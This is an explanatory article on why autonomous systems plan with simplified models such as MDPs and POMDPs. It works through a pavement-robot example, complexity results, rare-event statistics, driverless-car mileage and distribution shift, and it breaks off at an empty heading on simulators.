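# Why autonomous systems plan with simplified models, and how simplification causes unexpected behaviour

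## What is a planning model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to reach a goal that people have set. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars are examples. To choose an action, the system needs a description of what each action will do. This description, called its planning model, covers the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the outcomes those actions may have, and the time, energy or other resources they use. A designer may write the model by hand, or a program may extract it from data. Either way, the model is simpler than the world. The difference is often harmless, but sometimes it changes which action the system calculates to be best. The system can then do something nobody wanted, even though its calculations are correct. Model imprecision, as used here, means any difference between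 the model and the world that can change the choice of action.

The standard mathematical form for a planning model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) models a factory machine that sometimes breaks down. The state in this model consists only of how many items the machine has produced since somebody last examined each possible source of trouble.

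### A robot on a pavement

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot that travels along a pavement beside a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. The paper gives no route, travel times or penalty for sliding, so the ones used here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The robot must carry a parcel to a door ten stretches of pavement away. Each stretch takes 1 minute at high speed and 2 minutes at low speed, and the probability of sliding applies once per stretch. A slide leaves the robot in the street beside the end of that stretch. Climbing back adds a penalty of 20 minutes, which combines the wait for a gap in the traffic with an allowance for the danger.

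This is a stochastic shortest path problem, or SSP, which is an MDP with a start, a goal and the aim of reaching the goal at the lowest expected cost. It has six parts:

- $S$, the states: eleven positions on the pavement, counting the start and the door, and ten in the street.
- $A$, the actions: go fast or go slowly on the pavement, climb back when in the street.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For "go fast" it is 0.9 for the next pavement position and 0.1 for the street beside it.
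- $C(s,a)$, the cost of an action: 1, 2 or 20.
- $s_0$, the start.
- $S_G$, the goal, here the door, where costs stop.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, explained why a rule of this kind is enough. Listing every possible sequence of decisions in advance quickly becomes impractical, and it is also unnecessary, because a system that can always tell what to do now never needs to settle what it will do later. The value of a state is the expected total cost from that state to the goal. Write $V^*(s)$ for the lowest value that any policy can achieve. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

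$$V^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

$C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum is the expected cost of everything afterwards, calculated by weighting the value of each possible next state by its probability. The $\min$ selects the action with the smallest total. $V^*$ appears on both sides because, whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the state it led to. Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

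The robot's equation is easy to solve backwards from the door, whose value is 0. On the last stretch, going fast gives $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3$, and going slowly gives $2 + 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 20 = 2.4$. Going slowly is better because its total is lower, so the start of the last stretch has the value 2.4. The same comparison applies to every earlier stretch, and each adds 2.4, so the start of the route has the value 24 and the best policy is to go slowly all the way.

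Most problems contain loops and have no such convenient end to start from. A planner can then begin with any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side of the equation over and over. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proved that this converges to the one correct answer under mild conditions. At least one policy must be "proper", meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and every improper policy must have infinite cost from some state. The second condition is easy to break by accident. Give the robot a "wait" action that costs nothing, and never delivering the parcel costs 0, which beats 24. (The problem itself is older than its name. Eaton and Zadeh had studied it as the pursuit of a randomly moving target, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis confess to feeling "only slightly guilty" for giving it a fourth name.)

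Other planning models maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, and many of them discount future rewards. They multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step until the reward arrives. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) writes the total as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The pavement robot needs no discounting because it incurs no more costs once it reaches the door.

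So far the robot can see which state it is in. Suppose now that it cannot see whether the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet on half of all days, and the robot then slides with probability 0.18 at high speed and 0.04 at low speed. On dry days the figures are 0.02 and 0, so the averages are still 0.1 and 0.02. This situation can be modelled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each. Its policy assigns actions to beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states. The robot sets out with a belief of 0.5 that the pavement is wet. If it goes fast and slides on the first stretch, the belief rises to $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9$. If it goes fast and doesn't slide, the belief falls to about 0.46. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods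 for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

### The same robot without the slide

Designers save computing time by using reduced models, which keep only some of an action's outcomes. If the model leaves out the slide, "go fast" and "go slowly" both lead to the next position with certainty. In the Bellman equation, the choice on every stretch is then between 1 and 2, so the best policy in this model is to go fast all the way.

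| Policy for the whole route | Expected cost, slide left out | Expected cost, slide included | Chance of at least one slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 30 | 65% |
| Always slow | 20 | 24 | 18% |

The robot incurs a cost of 30 when it could have incurred 24. The forecast error is much larger, since the plan predicted a cost of 10. Saisubramanian warns in *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* that a less accurate model can give an overly optimistic view of the problem, with catastrophic results in extreme cases. More immediately, the robot's model does not include the slide, so its policy has no action for the street, and the robot must work out a new plan while standing in traffic.

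Whether the omission changes the robot's choice of speed depends on $R$, the cost of getting back. Going fast costs $1 + 0.1R$ per stretch and going slowly costs $2 + 0.02R$, so fast is better when $R$ is below 12.5. On a quiet lane where $R$ is 5, fast is the right choice with or without the slide, so the omission makes the forecast too low but does not change what the robot does.

### Ways of being wrong

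A model can be accurate and still include randomness. If the model gives the robot a one in fifty chance of sliding at low speed, a single slide doesn't make it wrong. Badings and colleagues use the example of a car to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The same push on the accelerator never gives exactly the same speed twice, and a probability distribution describes that variation well. But if the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, they lack a fact they could get by weighing it. Imprecision comes from gaps and errors, which can occur in any part of the model.

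The slide is a case of a missing outcome. The omission made the robot take too much risk, but an omission can also make a system too cautious. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes driverless cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Engineers later added the missing knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving.

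A model can list every outcome and assign the wrong probabilities. With a recovery cost of 20, the robot chooses high speed if the estimated probability of sliding at that speed is below 0.07. A designer who measured 0.06 instead of 0.1 would therefore get the same reckless behaviour as one who left slides out of the model. Badings and colleagues report that the best policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. They also point out that a correct probability can become wrong later, as motors wear out or rain sets in.

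Missing features are harder to spot. A model that leaves out the weather merges wet and dry pavement into one state. Its probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02 are both correct as averages, and the resulting plan to go slowly is right for the average day. On a dry day, though, going fast costs 1.4 per stretch and going slowly costs 2, so the robot goes slowly for no benefit. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite case of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages because its model has no information about slippery floor tiles.

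The objective can be wrong or incomplete even when the description of the world is accurate. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that speeds through puddles and drenches pedestrians. Its plan is optimal for travel time, but the objective includes no penalty for splashing people. On the pavement, suppose the designer sets the penalty for a slide at 10, which covers the delay but not the danger. Fast then has a cost of 2 per stretch and slow has a cost of 2.2, so the planner chooses fast.

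The last element is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the planner considers. Climbing back out of the street is a separate action, one step after the slide, so a planner that looks only one step ahead doesn't count it. That planner still compares 1 with 2, even though its model includes the slide with the right probability. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. On the last stretch, a discount factor below 0.625 makes going fast the better choice. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also model a parked electric car that can sell power back to the grid, planning in half-hour steps up to the longest time the owner might stay away. With a horizon of only one step, selling at the peak price looks like pure gain, because the owner's return to a half-charged battery lies beyond the horizon.

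Four of these errors make the pavement robot go fast: leaving out the slide, setting its probability too low, setting its penalty too low, and ending the search too soon. An observer who sees only a speeding robot cannot tell which part of the model needs repair.

### Simplification, ignorance and ordinary faults

A designer who removes the slide to make planning faster still has the fuller model. She can compare the two, list the states that the smaller one cannot reach, and put back any that turn out to be dangerous. Nobody can make such a list for the seagulls. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction between details that a model's makers leave out because they believe them to be irrelevant and information that nobody knew or observed. Since that belief can be mistaken, some cases fall in between, such as a designer who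 thought of puddles and judged that they would not matter.

Decision theorists call the most extreme form of ignorance deep uncertainty. In the definition that *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes, the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities in it, or how to value the outcomes. Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award* says, in describing her current research, that autonomous agents "often do not know when their internal understanding of the world is ...".

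Some failures look like model imprecision but have other causes. A programming error might make the planner pick the larger of two costs even though the model is right, or a position sensor might jam, which is a hardware fault. Sensor noise is different, because every sensor is noisy and a model can include the noise, which makes it a POMDP. A robot whose model treats each reading as certain has an imprecise model even when the sensor works to specification, and Badings and colleagues note that such a robot may sooner or later make a disastrous decision. Deliberate attacks are a separate subject, which both Mehta and colleagues and Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude.

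A robot can also fail because its task is impossible. If a pallet blocks the only route, a warehouse robot will fail however good its model is. Mehta and colleagues built a testing tool, AIProbe, to distinguish impossible tasks from errors in the robot. It gives the same task to the robot and to an independent search program, which tries sequences of actions in a simulator without using the robot's model. If the search finds a safe way to the goal and the robot does not, the error lies in the robot, though the test does not identify whether the fault is in the model or the training. If no safe way exists, someone has to change the environment, for example by moving the pallet.

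## Why can't a machine plan with a complete model?

An engineer could fix any one of the pavement robot's errors by adding what the model lacks, such as the slide or the weather. Including everything from the start is difficult because computing time can grow exponentially with the amount of detail. Even with faster computers, nobody could list everything that might matter.

### How details multiply

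Suppose the model records four yes-or-no facts about each of the ten stretches of pavement: whether it is wet, whether a pedestrian is on it, whether something blocks it, and whether a car is in the street beside it. Each of these 40 facts doubles the number of combinations, so there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. A table with one 8-byte value for each combination fills about 8.8 terabytes. The robot needs such a table for each of its 21 positions, for a total of 185 terabytes. A computer that updated a billion values per second would take 6.4 hours to apply the Bellman equation once to every state, and it would have to do this many times. With six facts per stretch instead of four, a single pass would take about 770 years.

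An MDP is easy to solve, though, relative to its number of states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) puts the work at the order of $K^4$ if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$. For each step and each state, the planner compares up to $K$ actions, and evaluating each action means summing over up to $K$ next states. Computer scientists call this polynomial time because the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But size here is counted in states, and each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles their number, so a computer with twice the speed and memory can handle at most one extra fact.

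In practice, a planner often runs out of memory first. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld report in *ReTrASE* that two standard methods that keep a table of values typically exhaust memory on large problems from the international planning competition. One of them stores values only for states that the system can reach from its start, but this lets it handle only modestly larger problems.

Designers also can't count on dividing the work among many processors. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that MDPs are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so highly parallel algorithms for them most likely do not exist. If every action has one certain outcome, parallel algorithms are very fast, which is one advantage of leaving chance out of a model.

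### The complexity results

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could do without the table. Complexity theory approaches this possibility by grouping problems according to the time or memory that their hardest cases require as the descriptions get longer. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the classes that matter for planning. In plain words they are:

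| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | Problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time |
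| NEXP | Problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ, so some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, although most complexity theorists are convinced that it does. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

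Planning is hard even when the planner has full knowledge and every outcome is certain. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a classical form of planning that meets these conditions. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action has preconditions that must hold before it and postconditions that hold after it. Bylander proved that determining whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. He did this by rewriting an arbitrary computation with limited memory as a planning problem, with an action for each step the computer could take at each place in its memory. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

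Part of the difficulty is that plans can be extremely long. For example, a row of 40 switches might be wired so that a switch turns on only if all the switches to its right are on, and turning it on turns those off. The switches then count upwards in binary, and getting from all off to all on takes $2^{40}-1$ steps. A computer can check whether such a plan exists using little memory. It tries every possible halfway state, checks whether each half of the plan is possible, and splits those halves the same way. It reaches single steps after about 40 rounds of halving, so it only ever holds a few dozen states in memory, but it may run for longer than anybody can wait.

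Planning is easy only under severe restrictions, such as allowing actions no preconditions. Even when each action has just one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is still unknown whether the problem is also NP-complete, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

Chance makes the general problem harder. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) considered MDPs described compactly, by facts and actions instead of a list of states. For these MDPs, determining whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability is EXP-complete. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in the length of the description. If plans may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.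 A better notation would not help, because Littman also showed how to translate the existing notations into one another without much growth in size.

When a system cannot see which state it is in, listing every state no longer makes planning easy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-complete. The wet pavement example helps show why. On each stretch, the robot chooses one of two speeds and either slides or does not, so there are four possible combinations. This produces about a million possible histories after ten stretches and 1.1 trillion after twenty, and a policy may need an action for each. Dobson and colleagues call this problem by its established name, the curse of history.

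A planner can use a belief in place of the history, and when the whole pavement is either wet or dry, that belief is a single number, the probability that it is wet. But if each of ten stretches may be wet or dry, there are 1,024 combinations, and each needs a probability. Even a planner that rounded these probabilities to tenths would face more than $10^{23}$ different beliefs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

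Planning can be undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for systems that act over an infinite or indefinite time and have only probabilistic information about their state. No algorithm can determine in every such case whether a policy exists that meets a given target, however much time and memory it has. Discounting makes this less of a problem in practice, because a planner can then ignore everything beyond some distant step and still come within any chosen margin of the best total. However, the planner still cannot always determine whether the total reaches an exact threshold.

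Planning is harder for several robots that must cooperate on the basis of separate observations than for one robot with a finite horizon. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more such robots is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, even if their combined observations would reveal the state exactly. Their proof uses a puzzle in which two robots each receive a location on a huge board and have to name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same tiling of the board, in which all neighbouring tiles match. Finding good policies for the robots therefore amounts to tiling the board, which is exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. This problem is provably intractable, whereas the intractability of planning for a single robot with a finite horizon rests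 on the belief that P and PSPACE differ.

### Easier cases and their price

None of these theorems rules out a good plan for a particular robot on a particular street. They concern the hardest cases, and their proofs use cases built to imitate computers or tiling puzzles, which a delivery robot is unlikely to meet. The blocks world, a standard exercise in which a planner has to restack a set of blocks, is easy in a slightly modified form that Bylander discusses. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is hard, but many users would accept a longer one.

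A planner can even choose actions without its computation growing with the number of states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) assumes only that the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. To choose an action in the current state, the algorithm simulates each of the $k$ available actions $C$ times. It does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of $H$ steps, where it sets all values to 0. It then applies the Bellman equation back up the tree, estimating each action's value by averaging over its $C$ samples instead of using transition probabilities, and giving each state the value of its best action.

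The running time is of the order of $(kC)^H$, so it does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and three samples of each, looking ten steps ahead takes about 73 million calls to the simulator, and looking twenty steps ahead takes over 4 quadrillion. Three samples are also too few for the pavement robot. There is a 73% chance that all three trials of "go fast" miss the slide, in which case that part of the tree omits it, as a model without slides would. A 95% chance of seeing the slide at least once takes 29 samples, which raises the ten-step search to over 400 quadrillion calls.

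The settings that guarantee a near-optimal choice are far larger. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed loss of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total), the theorem's formulas give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, so $(kC)^H$ has over 870 digits. These settings are impractical, and a smaller tree may well work, but without the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues also show that the exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, reduces it to a polynomial dependence, but with more restricted guarantees.

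Researchers have looked for conditions that real problems might satisfy and that make planning with hidden states feasible. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich and colleagues assumed that sensors are informative, meaning that if two beliefs about the state differ, the observations they predict differ by at least a fixed fraction of that difference. Under this assumption, a near-optimal policy has a description of only quasipolynomial size. Quasipolynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential, because the exponent rises only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

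Dobson and colleagues obtained quasipolynomial planning time from a weaker condition called decodability, which requires a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is less than one in a thousand. The planner cannot identify which guesses were right, but it can still summarise the past well enough by keeping the recent actions, observations and guesses, and the probability, for each recent step, that the last correct guess was made then. A designer can compute the best $\rho$ for her sensors in polynomial time, whereas computing the corresponding constant for the 2022 condition is NP-hard. Both conditions concern only the sensors, which she may be able to improve even if she can't change how the world behaves.

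A blind guess between two states is right half the time, so every two-state problem satisfies the decodability condition with $\rho = 0.5$. With the 1,024 combinations of wet and dry stretches, a blind guess gives a $\rho$ of about 0.001. The bound on planning time is exponential in $1/\rho$, so the sensors have to do much better than a blind guess. The bound also depends on the number of states. Decodability makes hidden information manageable, but it doesn't reduce the 1.1 trillion states in a model with 40 facts.

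### Conditions and effects without end

Even if a computer could solve a model of any size, someone would still have to write the model. The difficulty of listing every condition that an action needs in order to work is called the qualification problem. For example, going slowly takes the robot to the next stretch of pavement only if nothing blocks the way, the battery has charge, the wheels are not frozen, workers have not dug up the pavement overnight, and no child is holding on to the robot. However long the list, someone can think of another circumstance that would make the action fail. A designer can cover the unlisted circumstances with a small probability of failure, which may be right on average, but the robot will then plan the same way on a frosty morning as on any other, even though failure is more likely.

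An action's effects raise a similar difficulty, the ramification problem. When a robot moves forward, it also moves the parcel, drains the battery, leaves tracks on wet ground and may frighten a dog. A model can derive some of these effects from general rules, such as "whatever is in the tray moves with the robot", so the designer needn't list them for every action. But rules can leave the outcome ambiguous, and Bylander uses the term "ramification problem" only for this ambiguity. Suppose a rule states that the parcel is in the tray, on the ground or in somebody's hands. If an action removes it from the tray, the rule doesn't determine where it ends up. Bylander's models resolve such cases with a fixed order of preference among the facts, which the designer has to supply.

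General rules save the designer writing but also increase the planner's computing time. Planning is easy if actions have no preconditions, but Bylander proved that it becomes PSPACE-complete once the model includes rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", even if each action has just one postcondition.

Saisubramanian and colleagues name qualification, ramification and computational complexity as reasons why systems reason from models that lack relevant details. Their examples include a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Driving over a patch of floor cleans it only if the machine can pick up what lies there. Another robot, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, a hazard that emerged only after people in Asia began to use the machine. Using a simulator doesn't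 solve the problem, because people build simulators too, and a planner that samples from one lacks whatever the simulator leaves out. Data can supply some of the missing details, but only those that somebody has recorded.

### When the plan comes too late

Bylander began his paper by arguing that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, and added, "Presumably, robots don't have the time to perform intractable computations either." The robot on the pavement needs at least 10 minutes for a delivery, even if it goes fast and never slides. If it always goes slowly, it takes 24 minutes on average. A more detailed model can therefore save at most 14 minutes on a delivery, but one pass over the table for 40 facts takes 6.4 hours.

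The engineer could compute and store an action for every state in advance, which makes sense for a robot that serves the same street every day. This approach is doubtful when states are hidden. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, however much preparation is done, a system with only polynomial time and memory while it acts is unlikely to be able to carry out the best policy.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, therefore treat planning time and plan quality as two quantities to optimise together. The system plans briefly with a reduced model, starts to act on a plan that may be incomplete, and plans again if it reaches a situation the plan does not cover. Leaving out outcomes can sharply reduce the number of states the system can reach, which strongly affects how long their search methods take. Their measure of success includes the time spent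 replanning, so a planner cannot improve its score just by postponing work. For the pavement robot, leaving out the slide adds an average of 6 minutes per delivery, not counting any replanning in the street. If a minute of computing counts as a minute of delay, the smaller model is worth using only if it saves more than 6 minutes of planning per delivery.

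## Why doesn't more data make the model accurate?

An engineer who doubts the slide probabilities in the pavement robot's model can let the robot drive and count the slides. Suppose she already knows that going slowly costs 2.4 per stretch. The true probability of sliding at high speed is 0.1, and the robot will choose high speed if her estimate is below 0.07. After 50 fast stretches, there is a 25% chance that she has counted three slides or fewer, which puts her estimate below 0.07. After 500 stretches, the chance of an estimate that low is only about 1%. More data therefore corrects errors about common events, but it helps much less with rare events, and some errors remain however much data she collects.

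### Rare events

At low speed the robot slides on average once in fifty stretches. Ten slow deliveries cover 100 stretches, and the chance that they include no slide is about 13%, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. If the engineer uses the observed frequency as the probability in that case, she enters zero, and the model omits the slide just as if she had left it out to save computing time.

Even a record with no slides gives an upper limit on the probability of a slide. If an event has probability $p$ in each trial, the chance that $n$ independent trials pass without it is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly rule out any $p$ that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for small $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. After 100 stretches without a slide, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability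 is below 3%, a range that includes both zero and the true value of 2%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. At low speed, for example, the robot slides only on wet days, which make up half of all days. If all ten deliveries take place on the same day, the chance of seeing no slide is 51% instead of 13%. More deliveries on that day would hardly lower this chance, so the engineer needs to test on more days.

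Rare events matter most for large fleets. Suppose something dangerous happens on one trip in 10,000. A test programme of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. But a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day will encounter it about once a day.

### Counting miles

Road deaths are a well-studied example. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. The $3/n$ rule gives the answer for cars that never kill anybody: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Any death during the test would raise the requirement, and more demanding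 comparisons take much longer:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

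The precision of an estimate depends on how many events the tester has seen. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, whether they are deaths or slides. The fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could therefore measure its one-in-10,000 danger in about three months, but it would have to run into that danger about 96 times. Kalra and Paddock point out that better cars are harder to assess because they fail less often.

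When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is enough to detect a 20% difference in injuries, and Waymo reports significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas.

Waymo's total mileage is borderline for the easiest test on deaths. With no deaths, it would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the fleet matches the 2013 human rate. It would pass against the 2015 rate, which RAND testimony puts slightly higher, at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, because the requirement drops to about 267 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total three months earlier was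 220.6 million miles. At that pace, the fleet would need more than fifty years to reach the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% advantage, though a growing fleet would get there sooner and a larger advantage would take fewer miles to detect.

Waymo also counts only miles driven on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. It pools the miles of successive software versions because smaller groups would have less statistical power. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does not consider the present system for collecting crash data good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

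### The curse of rarity

Rare events make it harder for a system to learn from its data. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for neural networks, which learn in small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how the network's parameters should change, and averages the results. If only dangerous situations contain useful information for the task, and the changes suggested by ordinary driving cancel out on average, the ordinary examples still add random noise to every batch.

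Liu and Feng compared the usual average with one in which every ordinary example counts as zero. Both have the same expected value, but their variances $\sigma^2$, which measure the noise, differ greatly:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all examples}} \;\ge\; 10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{dangerous only}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(\text{dangerous})$$

If one example in a million is dangerous, $r$ is 6 and the usual average has at least a million times the variance. The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of examples, so a batch would have to be a million times larger to compensate. The proof assumes that dangerous and ordinary examples suggest changes of similar size. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. They regard the assumption as convenient for the proof but not strictly necessary in practice.

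The theorem suggests training on the dangerous examples alone. However, somebody must first define which situations are dangerous, and the definition changes with the task. Liu and Feng apply the idea to testing. Using only the dangerous moments in the data, they train the virtual vehicles around a driverless car to make the manoeuvres most likely to cause trouble. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that this sped up testing on test tracks by a factor of thousands. To convert the results into a crash rate for real roads, testers still need data from ordinary traffic on how often other drivers make such manoeuvres. The method also cannot produce a hazard that nobody has included in the virtual traffic.

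People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, without seeing every danger many times, because they already have general knowledge of objects, weather and other people's behaviour. Liu and Feng therefore consider models trained on very large amounts of text and images a promising way to reason about situations missing from driving data, although such models sometimes make things up. They also suggest making dangerous situations rarer, for example with defensive driving or roadside sensors that see around corners. But they warn that many existing methods for using the extra information from such sensors make decisions worse in dangerous situations, because the information arrives late and complicates the task.

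### Measurements for a whole model

So far the engineer has measured one probability at a time, but a planning model needs probabilities for every state and action. Suppose she wants each estimate to be within 0.03 of the truth, because a larger error could change the robot's choice of speed. For a probability $p$ and an allowed error $d$, a standard formula gives the number of trials as $p(1-p)(1.96/d)^2$. With $p = 0.1$ and $d = 0.03$, she needs 384 trials, and halving the allowed error would quadruple that number.

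The simple model has ten stretches and two speeds, so it needs 20 such estimates. These require about 7,700 measured stretches, or 770 deliveries, which is feasible. If the model also records 40 yes-or-no facts about the pavement, as in the previous section, each of the 1.1 trillion combinations needs its own 20 estimates. At one minute per stretch, a single robot would have to drive for about 16 billion years. Most combinations would also occur too rarely to measure.

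An engineer would instead assume that the chance of sliding depends only on the speed and on whether the stretch under the robot is wet. The model then needs only four probabilities, and fewer than a thousand stretches are enough to estimate each to within 0.03. The assumption makes the problem manageable by treating a huge number of different situations as the same. If it is wrong for some stretch, for instance because that stretch slopes towards the street, the robot will be overconfident there. A faster computer would not remove this reason for simplifying, because a detailed model without enough data consists mostly of guesses and may predict worse than a crude one.

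### Errors that remain with unlimited data

If the engineer never records the weather, she can't learn, even from a billion deliveries, that the chance of sliding at high speed is 0.18 on wet days and 0.02 on dry days. She may be able to add the weather to old data by looking it up for each date, but she can't look up whether a dog was standing in the robot's way.

Data can also come from the wrong conditions, a problem known as distribution shift. Suppose the engineer collects all her data during a dry summer, when the pavement is wet on one day in ten. The chance of sliding is then 0.036 at high speed and 0.004 at low speed. The cost per stretch is 1.72 at high speed and 2.08 at low speed, so the robot is right to go fast. In a season when half the days are wet, the cost of going fast rises to 3, against 2.4 for going slowly. More summer data would have made the engineer more confident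 in her estimate of 0.036 without correcting it for the wetter season.

Conditions can differ between places as well as over time. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that dirties rugs whenever it pushes a box across one. This may be rare when averaged over many buildings, but it happens constantly in a building with rugs on most of its floors. Waymo's data include hardly any driving in snow, and the same is true of the figures for human drivers that the company uses for comparison. The comparison is fair for the cities where the cars operate, but it is of little use for predicting how they would drive in a Minnesota winter.

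A system's own choices also limit what it can learn. A robot that always goes slowly learns nothing about high speed, no matter how many deliveries it makes. On a quiet lane where the penalty for getting back from the street is only 5, going fast would save it 0.6 per stretch, but it will never learn this from its records. Cars that always stop for seagulls gather no data on what the birds do when a car edges forward.

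One answer is to try actions because their results are unknown. Badings and colleagues describe a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the system plans with the most favourable model still in its range of possible models. A robot using this strategy tries high speed, and either it keeps doing well or the slides show that its model was too favourable. On the original street, measuring the high-speed probability to within 0.03 takes 384 fast stretches and causes about 38 slides into traffic. Learning this way may be unacceptable for a system that can injure people, which is why developers often let it make its mistakes in a simulator.

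### Simulators and blind spots

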